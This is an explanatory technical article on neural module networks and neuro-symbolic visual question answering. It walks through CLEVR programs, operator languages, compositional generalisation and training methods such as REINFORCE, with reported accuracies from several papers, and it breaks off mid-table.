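# Reasoning with pre-defined operators: how neuro-symbolic systems and neural module networks trade flexibility for compositionality

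## What it means to reason with a fixed set of operators

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbolic procedures like those a programmer writes. Neural module networks are similar, but each step of the procedure is itself a small neural network. Both answer a question by choosing steps from a fixed list, arranging them into a plan for that question, and carrying out the plan on an image, a text or a formal problem. The same "count" step is used for "How many cubes are there?" and "How many red things are behind the sphere?", so a system with the right steps can answer questions that combine them in ways it never saw in training. But people have to write the list of steps, and often they also have to label data to train each one. The usual alternative is a *generic network*, a single neural network that learns to go from input to answer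 without named steps or an explicit plan.

### One question, run by hand

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark of 100,000 images and almost a million questions. Each image shows three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours. The team's software generated a random list of objects and their positions, then rendered it as a picture, so every image comes with a complete record of its contents.

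The questions come from 90 templates, each pairing a skeleton program with about four English phrasings. The software fills in the blanks, runs the finished program on the record of the scene and stores the answer. Every question therefore has a ground-truth program, a correct sequence of steps from scene to answer. The artificial design was meant to stop networks from answering without looking at the image. In earlier collections, a network could answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" and usually be right, because people mostly asked about the ground when there was snow on it.

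One of the paper's own examples is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program reads from the inside out:

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

Imagine a scene with four objects. A small gray rubber cube stands at the front, a small green metal cylinder behind it, and at the back a large brown rubber cube and a small red metal sphere. The program runs like this:

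| Step | Operator | Input → output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | nothing → set of objects | all four objects |
| 2 | `filter_shape[cylinder]` | set → set | green cylinder |
| 3 | `unique` | set → single object | green cylinder |
| 4 | `relate[behind]` | single object → set | brown cube, red sphere |
| 5 | `filter_shape[cube]` | set → set | brown cube |
| 6 | `unique` | set → single object | brown cube |
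| 7 | `query_color` | single object → colour | brown |

Each row is an *operator*, a reusable step of reasoning with a fixed input type and output type. The arrangement of all seven is the *program* (some papers call it a layout). The fixed list of operators, together with the rules for combining them, is a *domain-specific language* (DSL). CLEVR's DSL has about two dozen functions. Besides those in the table, it has functions that count the objects in a set, check whether a set is empty, intersect or unite two sets, find objects that share a property, and compare numbers or attributes. `unique` takes a set and returns a single object if the set has exactly one member, and otherwise halts with an error. If the scene had a second cylinder, "the cylinder" would be ambiguous and the program would stop at step 3.

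At test time, a system receives only an image and a question in English. It needs a *program generator* to turn the question into a program and an *executor* to run the program on the image. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) defines the generator as z = π(q), where q is the question and z is the program, and the executor as a = φ(x, z), where x is the image and a is the answer. The executor can be ordinary code that processes a list of detected objects, or a set of *modules*, neural networks that each carry out one operator. The system connects these modules anew for each question, following the structure of the program.

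In the 2017 system, modules pass on a grid of numbers rather than the set of objects shown in the table. No code defines a cube, so the module for `filter_shape[cube]` has to learn what one is during training. Linking a symbol to what it refers to in the raw input is called *grounding*.

A right answer is only weak evidence that the steps were right. In the picture Johnson and colleagues print beside this question, both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored the cylinder would still answer correctly. In the four-object scene above, one cube is gray and the other is brown, so the same system could answer incorrectly.

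### What the list buys, and where it stops

Let F be a finite set of typed operators, and let L(F) be the set of all well-typed programs over F. Each program is either `scene` alone or an operator from F applied to programs in L(F) whose outputs have the types the operator accepts. (Constants such as "cube" and "behind" count as part of the operator's name, as in *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019).) Because programs can be nested, L(F) is infinite even though F is finite.

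Suppose that every operator returns the correct output for any correct input of its type, whatever step produced that input. Then the executor is correct on every program in L(F), by induction on program depth. The base case, `scene`, is correct by assumption. In any deeper program, the arguments of the outermost operator are shallower programs, which are correct by the induction hypothesis, so the outermost operator receives correct inputs and returns a correct output. This holds whether or not the combination of operators appeared in training. If the program generator also picks the right program, the answer is right.

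The number of possible phrases grows quickly as operators are combined. CLEVR has 8 colours, 3 shapes, 2 materials and 2 sizes, which makes 8 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15 filters. A description such as "big red cube" may mention or omit each property, so there are 9 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 descriptions, including "thing", which omits them all. Joining two descriptions with one of four spatial relations gives 324 × 4 × 324 = 419,904 phrases, such as "the small cube behind the red metal cylinder". A third object brings the count to about 544 million, while CLEVR's training set has roughly 700,000 questions. Adding a ninth colour takes one new filter and adds 98,496 two-object phrases.

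The assumption that every operator works in every context is a strong one, though, and for trained modules it has to be tested empirically. CLEVR programs can contain as many as 20 functions. If each step were right 99% of the time, errors were independent, and any error made the final answer wrong, a 20-step program would be right about 82% of the time.

Nothing is guaranteed outside L(F). For example, the question "How many spheres are behind any of the cubes?" uses only words familiar from CLEVR, but no program in the language answers it correctly for all scenes, because `relate` accepts a single object and the question needs it to accept a set. (Johnson and colleagues had to change the meaning of `relate` in this way for one of their analyses.) The best a program generator can do is choose a similar program, such as the one for "behind the cube", which gives the right number whenever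 the scene contains exactly one cube. Such approximations sometimes work well, but more training cannot make them correct for all scenes. The *coverage* of F is the share of a task's questions that it can express.

A fixed set of operators can cover every question in CLEVR because the questions were generated from programs built from such a set. This makes CLEVR useful for studying how operators recombine, but not for measuring what a system loses by being limited to a fixed set. The CLEVR paper warns that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the dataset and still fail to generalise to real settings.

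Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, starts from nearly the same definition (a finite set of operations, and correctness on every expression they generate, at any depth). Wei points out that a compiler with hard-coded rules meets this definition without any training examples, though no one would say it had discovered anything. On SLOG, a benchmark that asks systems to interpret unfamiliar sentence structures, Wei cites 70.8% for neuro-symbolic systems with built-in linguistic knowledge and 40.6% for plain Transformers, the standard architecture of language models. Wei attributes the gap to a difference in what each system had to learn, because the neuro-symbolic systems were given the rules of meaning. Wei also argues that a plain Transformer cannot learn the full ability, but this claim is much less secure because it depends on an unproved assumption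 in complexity theory and on one particular model of learning. The distinction between learned and given rules does not depend on that claim, and a benchmark score alone does not show whether a system learned its rules or was given them.

### Where the demand came from

The idea that a reasoning system *ought* to handle all combinations of its parts is older than any of these systems. Its classic statement is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on neural networks in which Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that human thought has two properties that the networks of their day did nothing to explain.

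*Productivity* is the capacity to understand, in principle, an unlimited number of sentences from finite means. Some defenders of networks objected that real people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". So Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on *systematicity*, which doesn't require an unlimited capacity. The ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps, since one can learn any page without the rest, but native speakers don't. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the best explanation is that sentences and thoughts consist of parts, and that a part makes approximately the same contribution wherever it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, so knowing "kicked"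 and "bucket" is little help with "the man kicked the bucket". The induction above depends on the same assumption, applied to operators instead of words.

How a speaker uses a new word can show whether they know a grammar or have memorised sentences. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised each sentence separately. Both would behave the same way on those 100 sentences. But if they learned a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker who knew the rule could immediately use that name with the other nine predicates.

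*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests machine-learning models for systematicity with combinations of familiar parts that never occurred together in training, and for productivity with sequences longer than any in training. Success at both is commonly called *compositional generalization*.

Generic networks of the 2010s did badly on such tests. Johnson and colleagues trained several on a version of CLEVR in which cubes were only grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were only the other four colours, then tested them with the palettes swapped. The best network's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which had all eight colours in both training and testing, stayed about the same.

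Researchers disagree about whether passing such tests would answer the original challenge. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that the 1988 question was why minds with gaps do not occur, and that a list that happens to be complete does not explain why it is complete. They also re-examined a Transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 to be compositional, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems inside it. This result, from one model on toy languages, is weak evidence about today's large language models, which, as Russin and colleagues point out, write complex grammatical sentences and working code without any strong built-in assumption of compositional structure.

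The one option Fodor and Pylyshyn left for neural networks was to implement a symbolic system. Neural module networks do this explicitly, with neural steps in a symbolic arrangement. The induction over L(F) explains why there should be no gaps, as long as its assumption about the modules holds.

### Who supplies the labels

Besides choosing F, the designers have to train the generator and the executor, and systems differ greatly in how much supervision they need. Three kinds of training signal are common, shown here for the cube-and-cylinder question. A *program label* pairs the English question with its correct program, the line of code above. A *module label* gives the correct output of a single step, such as "the objects behind the cylinder are these two", or of the perception that feeds it, such as "this is a large brown rubber cube". *Answer-only training* provides just the final answer,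 "brown".

The answer "brown" gives a learner little information, at most three bits, because it picks out one of eight colours. In the four-object scene, the program for "What color is the large thing?" also produces "brown", so a learner that finds that program gets the same reward as one that finds the right program.

Johnson and colleagues describe a deadlock in training their 2017 system. The functions mean nothing until the generator produces the right program, but the executor must learn what they mean from programs that may be wrong. Choosing a program is also a discrete step, so error signals can't be passed back through it in the usual way. The researchers instead used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that rewards programs that happen to lead to correct answers, but they still needed some program labels to get started.

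*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) describes a system that learns from images, questions and answers alone, without further labels. Its designers still chose the operators in advance, fixing both the DSL and a deterministic procedure for executing it.

The cost of annotation is easy to miss in CLEVR because the same software generated the questions, program labels and scene records. For questions that people ask in their own words, someone has to annotate the programs, which Johnson and colleagues call expensive.

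### The charge

In *MORSE*, Fu and Frank (2023) grant that methods with pre-defined rules or modules compose well. But these methods need rules specified in advance and extra training data for each module, which Fu and Frank argue limits them to well-defined tasks. They add that the symbolic steps are brittle, and that errors accumulate when training has no labels for the intermediate steps.

Fu and Frank had a stake in this criticism because they were proposing an alternative, a Transformer whose modules specialise during training. Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), who also propose an alternative, repeat the criticism in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. They survey solvers for visual puzzles and find that designers typically define the symbolic vocabulary themselves instead of letting the system discover it, which limits the solvers to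 benchmarks that come with the necessary annotations.

The limitations reported by people who build with hand-written operators are probably more telling. *Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners* (2025) describes a system for geometry diagrams whose rules cover points, lines, circles and polygons. According to its limitations section, adding any new geometric concept requires changing the formal grammar and the rendering engine by hand. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) presents a solver for abstract puzzles that uses 22 patterns its designers worked out from 100 training tasks. They call the patterns incomplete and trace some failures to gaps in what the domain-specific language can express. They had to write a new set of patterns for another benchmark.

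The amount and kind of flexibility lost to a fixed set of operators may differ between systems. Assessing each one requires knowing who chose the operators, what labels the training used, how much better the system did on new combinations than a generic network, and which questions no program in its language could express.

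## The first neural module network

Jacob Andreas and three colleagues circulated the first neural module network in 2015, a year before CLEVR, and trained it using only answers as supervision. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that questions overlap. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?", so a network that has learned to find dogs for one question should be able to reuse that skill for another.

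### Five types of module

Most of the modules in the system pass each other an *attention*, a grid of weights laid over the image like a heat map, with high weights on the regions that matter. The team defined five types of module by what goes in and what comes out:

| Type | Input → output | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend` | image → attention | highlight regions that match a word | `attend[red]` |
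| `re-attend` | attention → attention | move the highlight elsewhere | `re-attend[above]` |
| `combine` | two attentions → attention | merge two highlights | `combine[and]` |
| `classify` | image and attention → label | describe the highlighted region | `classify[color]` |
| `measure` | attention → label | judge the highlight itself, for example whether it is empty | `measure[is]` |

`attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` have the same internal design but different weights. The designers fixed only the five module types. The words in the training questions determined which modules of each type existed, so a word that never occurred in training had no trained module.

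The program generator consisted of the off-the-shelf Stanford dependency parser followed by hand-written rules. The parser marks the grammatical relations between the words of a question. The rules keep the words closely connected to the question word or the main verb and drop most of the others, so "what color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`. The rules then turn this expression into a program. The innermost words become `attend` modules, a word such as "above" that applies to one phrase becomes `re-attend`, and `combine` joins branches that meet. The outermost module is `measure` for yes/no questions and `classify` for all others.

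For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the result is:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Imagine a picture with a green circle in the centre, a red square directly above it and a blue triangle to its left. If every module does its job, the program runs like this:

| Step | Module | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `attend[circle]` | highlight on the green circle |
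| 2 | `re-attend[above]` | highlight moves to the region above the circle |
| 3 | `attend[red]` | separate highlight on the red square |
| 4 | `combine[and]` | only the overlap stays lit, which is the red square |
| 5 | `measure[is]` | the highlight is not empty, so "yes" |

If the red square were below the circle, the two highlights would not overlap at step 4 and the answer would be "no". The rules drop the word "shape", which does not affect the answer here.

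A heat map can cover one circle or two, so this language needs no equivalent of CLEVR's `unique`, and a second circle would not halt the program. But the types also limit what programs can express. `classify` and `measure` produce labels, and no module takes a label as input, so no program can identify the colours of two objects and then compare them. CLEVR's language has a dedicated function for that comparison.

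### Roles learned from answers

Module names such as `attend[circle]` and `combine[and]` are a notational convenience, as Andreas and colleagues stress. Before training, `attend[circle]` is no more a circle detector than a square detector, and nothing makes `combine[and]` compute an overlap instead of a difference. The modules have no labels for their own outputs, so they learn their roles from the final answers and from keeping the same weights in every program that uses them.

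The slides for a talk about the work by Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, "Is there a red shape above a circle?" (yes) and "What color is the shape right of a circle?" (blue). Both programs contain the same `circle` module, so an error on either question adjusts the same weights. If the module highlighted squares, the rest of both programs would work from the wrong shapes. Over many such questions, the weights that reduce errors across all the programs are usually those that make the module find circles.

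Training was simple because the parser had already fixed the program. For a given program z, the assembled network is an ordinary neural network that outputs a probability for each answer, so the team could choose the weights W that maximise

Σ log p(a | x, z; W)

over all training examples, where x is the image and a the correct answer. Error signals flow back through every module in the usual way. The deadlock that Johnson and colleagues later met, in which the generator and the executor each need the other to be right first, doesn't arise when the generator is fixed in advance. One complication is that common modules receive far more updates than rare ones. The team found that optimisers which adapt the step size for each weight worked substantially better than plain gradient descent.

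"Answer-only" describes the labels collected for this task, but the system also relied on components trained with other labelled data. The parser had learned from sentences that linguists had annotated, and for photographs the modules received features from VGGNet, a network already trained to recognise objects. The evidence that the modules learned their intended roles is informal. The team inspected the colour detectors and attention shifts and found that they behaved as expected, but reported no accuracy for individual modules.

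### A large gain on synthetic questions

The team made SHAPES to test composition directly. It has 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, with 64 images per question (15,616 in all). Each question combines two to four attributes, shapes or relations. The module network answered 90.6% correctly. A generic network that fed image features and the question into an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word) reached 65.3%, barely better than the 63.0% from always giving the most common answer.

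The size of a question is the number of modules in its program, so the example above has size 5. In a second experiment the team removed all questions of size 6 from the training set:

| Accuracy (%) | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.4 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Generic network | 71.9 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Module network | 89.7 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| Module network, no size-6 questions in training | 97.7 | 91.1 | 89.7 |

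The module network did at least as well on the longest questions (size 6) when they were left out of its training as when they were included. This is a small test of productivity, since these questions are only one module longer than the longest ones in training. The generic network did no better than guessing on size-6 questions, even though it had trained on them.

The 25-point gap partly reflects a weak baseline. A stronger generic network in the slides, which uses attention but has no modules, scored 76.5%, still 14 points behind the module network. SHAPES also suits the module network, just as CLEVR suits its own language, because the team wrote the questions with this kind of structure in mind.

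### A small gain on photographs

The VQA dataset was a harder test of coverage. It has more than 200,000 images, each with three questions that people wrote in their own words. For this task, the team added an LSTM that reads the whole question and predicts an answer without using a program. The final answer comes from a weighted geometric average of the LSTM's probabilities and the module network's.

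| Accuracy on VQA (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Generic network, image and question | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Module network alone | 70.7 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| Module network plus LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The full system beat the generic network by about one point, compared with 25 points on SHAPES. Most of the questions need only one or two pieces of information from the image, which leaves little for composition to improve. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) make the same point in their survey *Visual Question Answering* and add that the published results used only some of the possible modules, presumably to avoid overfitting.

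These figures come from a preprint rather than the conference version, and the one for the module network alone is doubtful. An early draft gave it as 42.7%, below the LSTM that gets no image input. The later figure of 54.8% doesn't fit the rest of its row. The other rows imply that about 41% of the questions were yes/no, 11% asked for a number and 48% were of other kinds, a mix that would give the module network an average of about 52%. The combined system also improved, and the team's follow-up paper lists its 2015 model at 58.7%. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Question Answering* that large models pretrained on images and text have since raised accuracy on such questions significantly.

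The breakdown by question type is more informative than the disputed total. Without its own LSTM, the module network scored well above the question-only LSTM on "other" questions, where it had to find something and describe it, but 7.5 points below it on yes/no questions. The team attributed the yes/no deficit to overfitting, and adding the LSTM nearly closed the gap.

The LSTM supplied two kinds of information that the program lacked. The first was grammar. The rules reduce both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to `what(fly)`, but the right answers are "kite" and "kites". The second was prior knowledge about likely answers. If the image is unclear, "brown" is a more sensible guess than "green" for the colour of a bear.

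But the LSTM also let the system answer without composing anything. In *C-VQA*, Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) tested how well such systems performed when those priors were no longer reliable. They rearranged the VQA data so that no question-answer pair appeared in both training and test. For example, a system might train on green plates and red stop lights, then be tested on a red plate. The module network's accuracy fell from 54.83% on the original split to 49.05%. This 5.8-point drop was the smallest among the five systems tested; the others dropped by 6.8 to 10.6 points.

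The module network's advantage over the next most robust system was only one point, and that system, a generic network, still had the highest accuracy on the new split (54.15%). Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the LSTM caused the module network's losses, because the priors it learned in training no longer held. This is plausible, but they did not report a run without the LSTM. Later tests of recombination used synthetic images, which give much tighter control over what is new.

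### When the parser picks the wrong words

The team checked the first 50 parses in the training set by hand. For questions about simple properties of objects, 80–90% were right. Parses of more complicated questions often included irrelevant words. "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)` instead of `is(people, work)`. The resulting program has modules for finding "people" and "likely", but none for "work".

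Better modules can't correct a parsing error, because the parser sets the structure of the network before any module processes the image. Wu and colleagues call parsing a bottleneck for this reason. During training, a wrong program also sends misleading error signals to the modules it includes.

Even the parse that the team wanted is a rough approximation. It omits "most likely" and "day", and it reduces a judgement about what people are doing to whether something people-like and something work-like coincide in the picture. A perfect parser would still have to express the question with five types of module that mostly deal with regions of an image. The example therefore combines a parsing error with a gap in what the modules can express, and a wrong answer wouldn't show which one caused it.

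### Choosing among candidate programs

The team's next system, the dynamic neural module network, addressed the first of these problems. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) kept the parser but let it propose several programs instead of one, and trained a small network to choose among them.

The parser first picks out the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to a form of "to be". Each becomes a program fragment. For "What cities are in Georgia?" the fragments are `find[city]` and `relate[in](lookup[Georgia])`, where `find` and `relate` play roughly the roles of `attend` and `re-attend`, and `lookup` directly selects a named entry in a database. The system then takes each non-empty subset of the fragments, joins its members with `and`, and puts one of two possible modules on top. Two fragments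 have three such subsets, which gives six candidate programs.

A ranking network scores each candidate z for a question q:

s(z | q) = aᵀσ(B·h(q) + C·f(z) + d)

Here h(q) is an LSTM's summary of the question, f(z) lists which modules the candidate contains and with which words, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and a, B, C and d are learned. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scoring a candidate takes much less compute than running it on an image, so during training the system samples one candidate and runs only that. Backpropagation trains its modules, while REINFORCE trains the ranking network, using the log-probability that the sampled program gave to the correct answer as the reward. Training still needs no program labels, since the parser keeps the list of candidates short enough for trial and error to work.

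On VQA, choosing among programs raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.4%. The team got the best results with very simple programs that used only `find`, `and` and `describe` (the successor to `classify`), so there was little to choose between. The benefit was clearer on GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about United States geography that the system answers from a database. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% on the original questions, or about seven more correct answers, and from 35.7% to 42.9% on a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", where picking the right structure matters more. The team had redesigned some modules so that the system could use a database. The new `relate` module, and a new `exists` module that checks whether anything is highlighted, do not depend on an image's two-dimensional layout, so they can work on database entries such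 as cities as well as on regions of a photograph.

The ranking network, however, can only choose from the candidates that the parser and the rules propose. These are all nearly flat, with at most one `and`, which Andreas and colleagues judged sufficient for most of the examples in their two tasks but which was not sufficient for CLEVR. When the rules find no usable fragments in a question, the system falls back on the same default network. Johnson and colleagues ran the parsing rules on 10,000 questions from each dataset and found that this happened for 7.8% of VQA questions and 28.9% of CLEVR questions. These figures understate the problem because they leave out questions for which the rules produced only wrong candidates. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) call such off-the-shelf parsers "brittle" and replace the parser with a network that learns to predict the program.

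## Predicting programs from questions on CLEVR

In 2017, two teams replaced the parser with a trained network. Hu and colleagues kept modules with specialised designs, while Johnson and colleagues gave every module the same design and let training determine what each one did. Johnson and colleagues took their operators from CLEVR, so their language could express all of its questions.

### Writing a program one function at a time

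A program is a tree, but the networks that were good at producing language in 2017 produced sequences. Johnson and colleagues flattened the tree by writing each function before its inputs. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" becomes:

`query_color unique filter_shape[cube] relate[behind] unique filter_shape[cylinder] scene`

Branching programs work the same way. "How many things are red or cubes?" becomes `count union filter_color[red] scene filter_shape[cube] scene`. The sequence needs no brackets because each function takes a fixed number of inputs. `union` takes two, so its inputs must be the two subprograms that follow it, `filter_color[red] scene` and `filter_shape[cube] scene`.

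The program generator is a sequence-to-sequence model. One LSTM encodes the question as a vector, and a second LSTM generates the program from that vector, choosing each function based on the ones before it. At test time, it always chooses the most probable next function. If the sequence ends before every function has its inputs, the system fills the missing inputs with `scene`. It drops any leftover functions. Every output is therefore a program that will run, though it may not fit the question.

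### One design for every module

Each module takes a block of 128 grids of 14 by 14 numbers and returns a block of the same size. It passes the input through two layers of 3×3 filters and adds the result to the original input, a standard design called a residual block. These layers give each module about 295,000 weights. Modules with two inputs, such as `union`, first merge them into one block. After the last module, a small classifier turns the final block into one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers.

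With a uniform design, adding an operator doesn't require a new architecture. But the executor drops the types in CLEVR's language. `count` and `filter_color[red]` return the same kind of block and differ only in their learned weights, so a program that filters a count, which is nonsense in the original language, runs without an error.

The team checked this by plotting which image regions most affected the answer as they lengthened a question one module at a time. The regions matched the objects in the question, and they moved when a single module was swapped (purple for blue, left for right, "and" for "or"). As with the first module network, this evidence is informal and comes from chosen pictures.

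### REINFORCE and the three training stages

Training is simple when every question has a program label. The generator learns to translate questions into programs, and the modules learn by backpropagation from images, correct programs and answers. Without program labels, backpropagation cannot pass through the generator's discrete choices.

REINFORCE gets around this by sampling. Let p(z | q) be the probability that the generator writes program z for question q, and let R(z) be the reward for running z. The aim is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ p(z | q) R(z), summed over all programs. Its gradient with respect to the generator's weights is

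∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p(z | q) = Σ p(z | q) R(z) ∇log p(z | q)

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p to turn the sum into an average over programs drawn from the generator. The system can estimate this average by drawing one program, running it and observing the reward, without needing the derivative of R.

Johnson and colleagues set the reward to 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracted a running average of recent rewards. Suppose the system has lately answered 60% of questions correctly, so the average is −0.4. A right answer then counts as +0.4 and makes the sampled program more likely, while a wrong answer counts as −0.6 and makes it less likely. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their expected value.

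The reward is still a crude signal. A program's log-probability is the sum of its functions' log-probabilities, so one reward pushes all of them in the same direction. If a seven-function program gives a wrong answer because one function is wrong, the six correct functions also become less likely.

Training from scratch makes this much worse. CLEVR's language has 30 functions with one input, counting `filter_color[red]` and `filter_color[blue]` separately, so the program for the cube and cylinder is one of 30⁶ = 729 million chains of the same length. Even if the generator finds it, the untrained modules will probably return a wrong answer, and the generator is then penalized for the right program. On a yes/no question, a wrong program gets the full reward by luck about half the time, and the modules then train on that program. All one-input modules start with the same design, so a system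 that used the "red" module to count and the "count" module to find red things would answer just as well.

The team broke the deadlock with a small set of program labels and three stages of training:

1. Train the generator on questions paired with correct programs.
2. Freeze the generator and train the modules on the full set of images, questions and answers, using the programs the generator predicts.
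3. Fine-tune both together with REINFORCE, using answers only.

By the third stage the function names already have meanings, so a right answer is decent evidence for the program that produced it.

### What the program labels bought

All versions of the system trained on the answers to CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions. They differed in how many of those questions came with a program:

| System | Program labels | Accuracy on CLEVR (%) |
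|---|---|---|
| Program generator and modules | 700,000 | 96.9 |
| Program generator and modules | 18,000 | 95.4 |
| Program generator and modules | 9,000 | 88.6 |
| Best generic network in the paper | none | 73.2 |
| People (crowdworkers) | – | 92.6 |

CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 labels cover at most 4% of them. The generator wrote nearly all the others correctly too, so it had clearly learned something about how programs fit together. Halving the labels to 9,000 lowered accuracy by another 6.8 points. Accuracy on questions that ask whether there are fewer or more of one thing than another fell from about 97% to 76–78%, while accuracy on questions that compare two objects' colours, sizes, shapes or materials stayed above 94%.

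The modules also needed many answers to train on. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced a generic network called MAC, compared systems trained on a tenth of CLEVR. MAC reached 85.5% accuracy. The earlier systems in the comparison, including the module network with full program labels, scored between 49.0% and 54.9%, not far above the 42.1% from giving the most common answer to each type of question. At this scale, reusable modules did not reduce the number of examples needed.

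### Specialised modules and expert programs

Hu and colleagues built more knowledge into the modules. Their End-to-End Module Networks have a dozen kinds, most of which pass each other a single heat map, as in the first module network. Some have nothing to learn. `and` takes the lower of two heat maps at each point, and `or` takes the higher. Others get their meaning from the question. Instead of one module for "red" and another for "cube", there is a single `find` module, and the generator tells it which words to look for by placing weights on the words of the question. The vector it receives is

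x = Σ αᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ represents the i-th word and αᵢ is its weight. In one example, `find` gave weight to "right" as well as "metallic red thing", and searched mainly the left half of the image. This made sense because the next step would look to the right of whatever it found.

Their results on CLEVR show how much the program labels mattered:

| Training of Hu and colleagues' system | Accuracy on CLEVR (%) |
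|---|---|
| From answers only, with REINFORCE | 69.0 |
| Imitating expert programs | 78.9 |
| Imitating expert programs, then REINFORCE | 83.7 |
| Generic network with attention | 68.5 |

The expert programs came from CLEVR's own program labels, which the team converted to its modules with hand-written rules. When trained only on answers, without these programs, a system with carefully designed modules did only half a point better than a network with no modules. On questions comparing two objects' attributes, the modular system scored between 49% and 54%, about chance. Answer-only training reached 96.2% on SHAPES, where programs have at most six modules. So it can work when the space of programs is small, but CLEVR's is far larger.

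Accuracy on questions that compare colours rose from 52.5% to 82.8% in the last stage, because the system could now depart from the expert programs. In one case it added an extra `filter` that removed stray highlights from the background before a comparison. The expert programs were good enough to start from, but they weren't the best ones for these modules.

The total scores don't show how much of the gap between 83.7% and 96.9% comes from using identical rather than specialised modules, because the two systems also differ in other ways. They used different pretrained networks to process the image, and Johnson and colleagues' modules pass each other 128 grids, while Hu and colleagues' mostly pass one.

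### New colours and longer questions

The induction over programs in L(F) assumed that each operator works in any context. Johnson and colleagues tested their modules on the version of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%, while the best generic network in their comparison fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The module network was still ahead but lost about twice as many points, and it had no advantage over a generic network on questions about an object's colour or shape. If no cube in training is red, training doesn't require the `filter_color[red]` module to separate the colour red from shape. The module had learned a meaning that held only for the training scenes, so it could fail on new ones even when the program was correct and its parts were familiar.

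The team then fine-tuned on 30,000 questions from the swapped version, without program labels, and accuracy rose to 92.7%, against 75.8% for the generic network. FiLM, a better generic network that uses the question to rescale image features, closed that gap, scoring 75.6% before such fine-tuning and 96.9% after it (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017).

Longer questions caused a different failure. Johnson and colleagues split CLEVR's question templates by average program length, with fewer than 16 functions counting as short. They trained on short questions only, then fine-tuned on short and long ones together, using answers but no program labels for the long ones:

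| Accuracy (%) | Short | Long | Short, after fine-tuning | Long, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program generator and modules | 95.9 | 55.3 | 95.6 | 77.8 |
| Best generic network | 74.2 | 64.3 | 74.2 | 67.8 |

On long questions, the system designed for composition scored nine points lower than a network that did not use programs. In one published error, the question asked whether the matte blocks in front of the small yellow cylinder outnumbered "the red rubber spheres to the left of the large red shiny cylinder". The correct program has 20 functions, but the generator produced one with 15, which compared the number of blocks with the number of large red shiny cylinders instead of the spheres. It identified the right objects but skipped a step, apparently because its training had not included programs that long.

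The team froze the modules during fine-tuning, so the entire 22.5-point gain came from better programs. REINFORCE worked well here, where, unlike in training from scratch, the modules already performed meaningful operations. The remaining gap of almost 18 points between short and long questions could come from either the program generator or the modules, since the modules had never trained on long programs.

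The induction covers only the executor. A generic sequence model generates the programs, and it can fail on longer outputs like any other generic network. Adding operators or improving modules would not have fixed this.

### Questions that people asked

To test their system on less orderly language, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans. Crowdworkers wrote questions about CLEVR images that would be "hard for a smart robot to answer" but whose answers exist in CLEVR. Three other workers tried each question, and the team dropped any question that most of the three got wrong. That left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing, none with program labels.

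The team fine-tuned only the generator, again with REINFORCE. It learned to send new words to old modules, such as "box" to the module for cubes, and when no program fitted exactly it often found a close one. Later papers used the same test, mostly with generic networks:

| System | Labels besides answers | Trained on CLEVR only (%) | Fine-tuned on human questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
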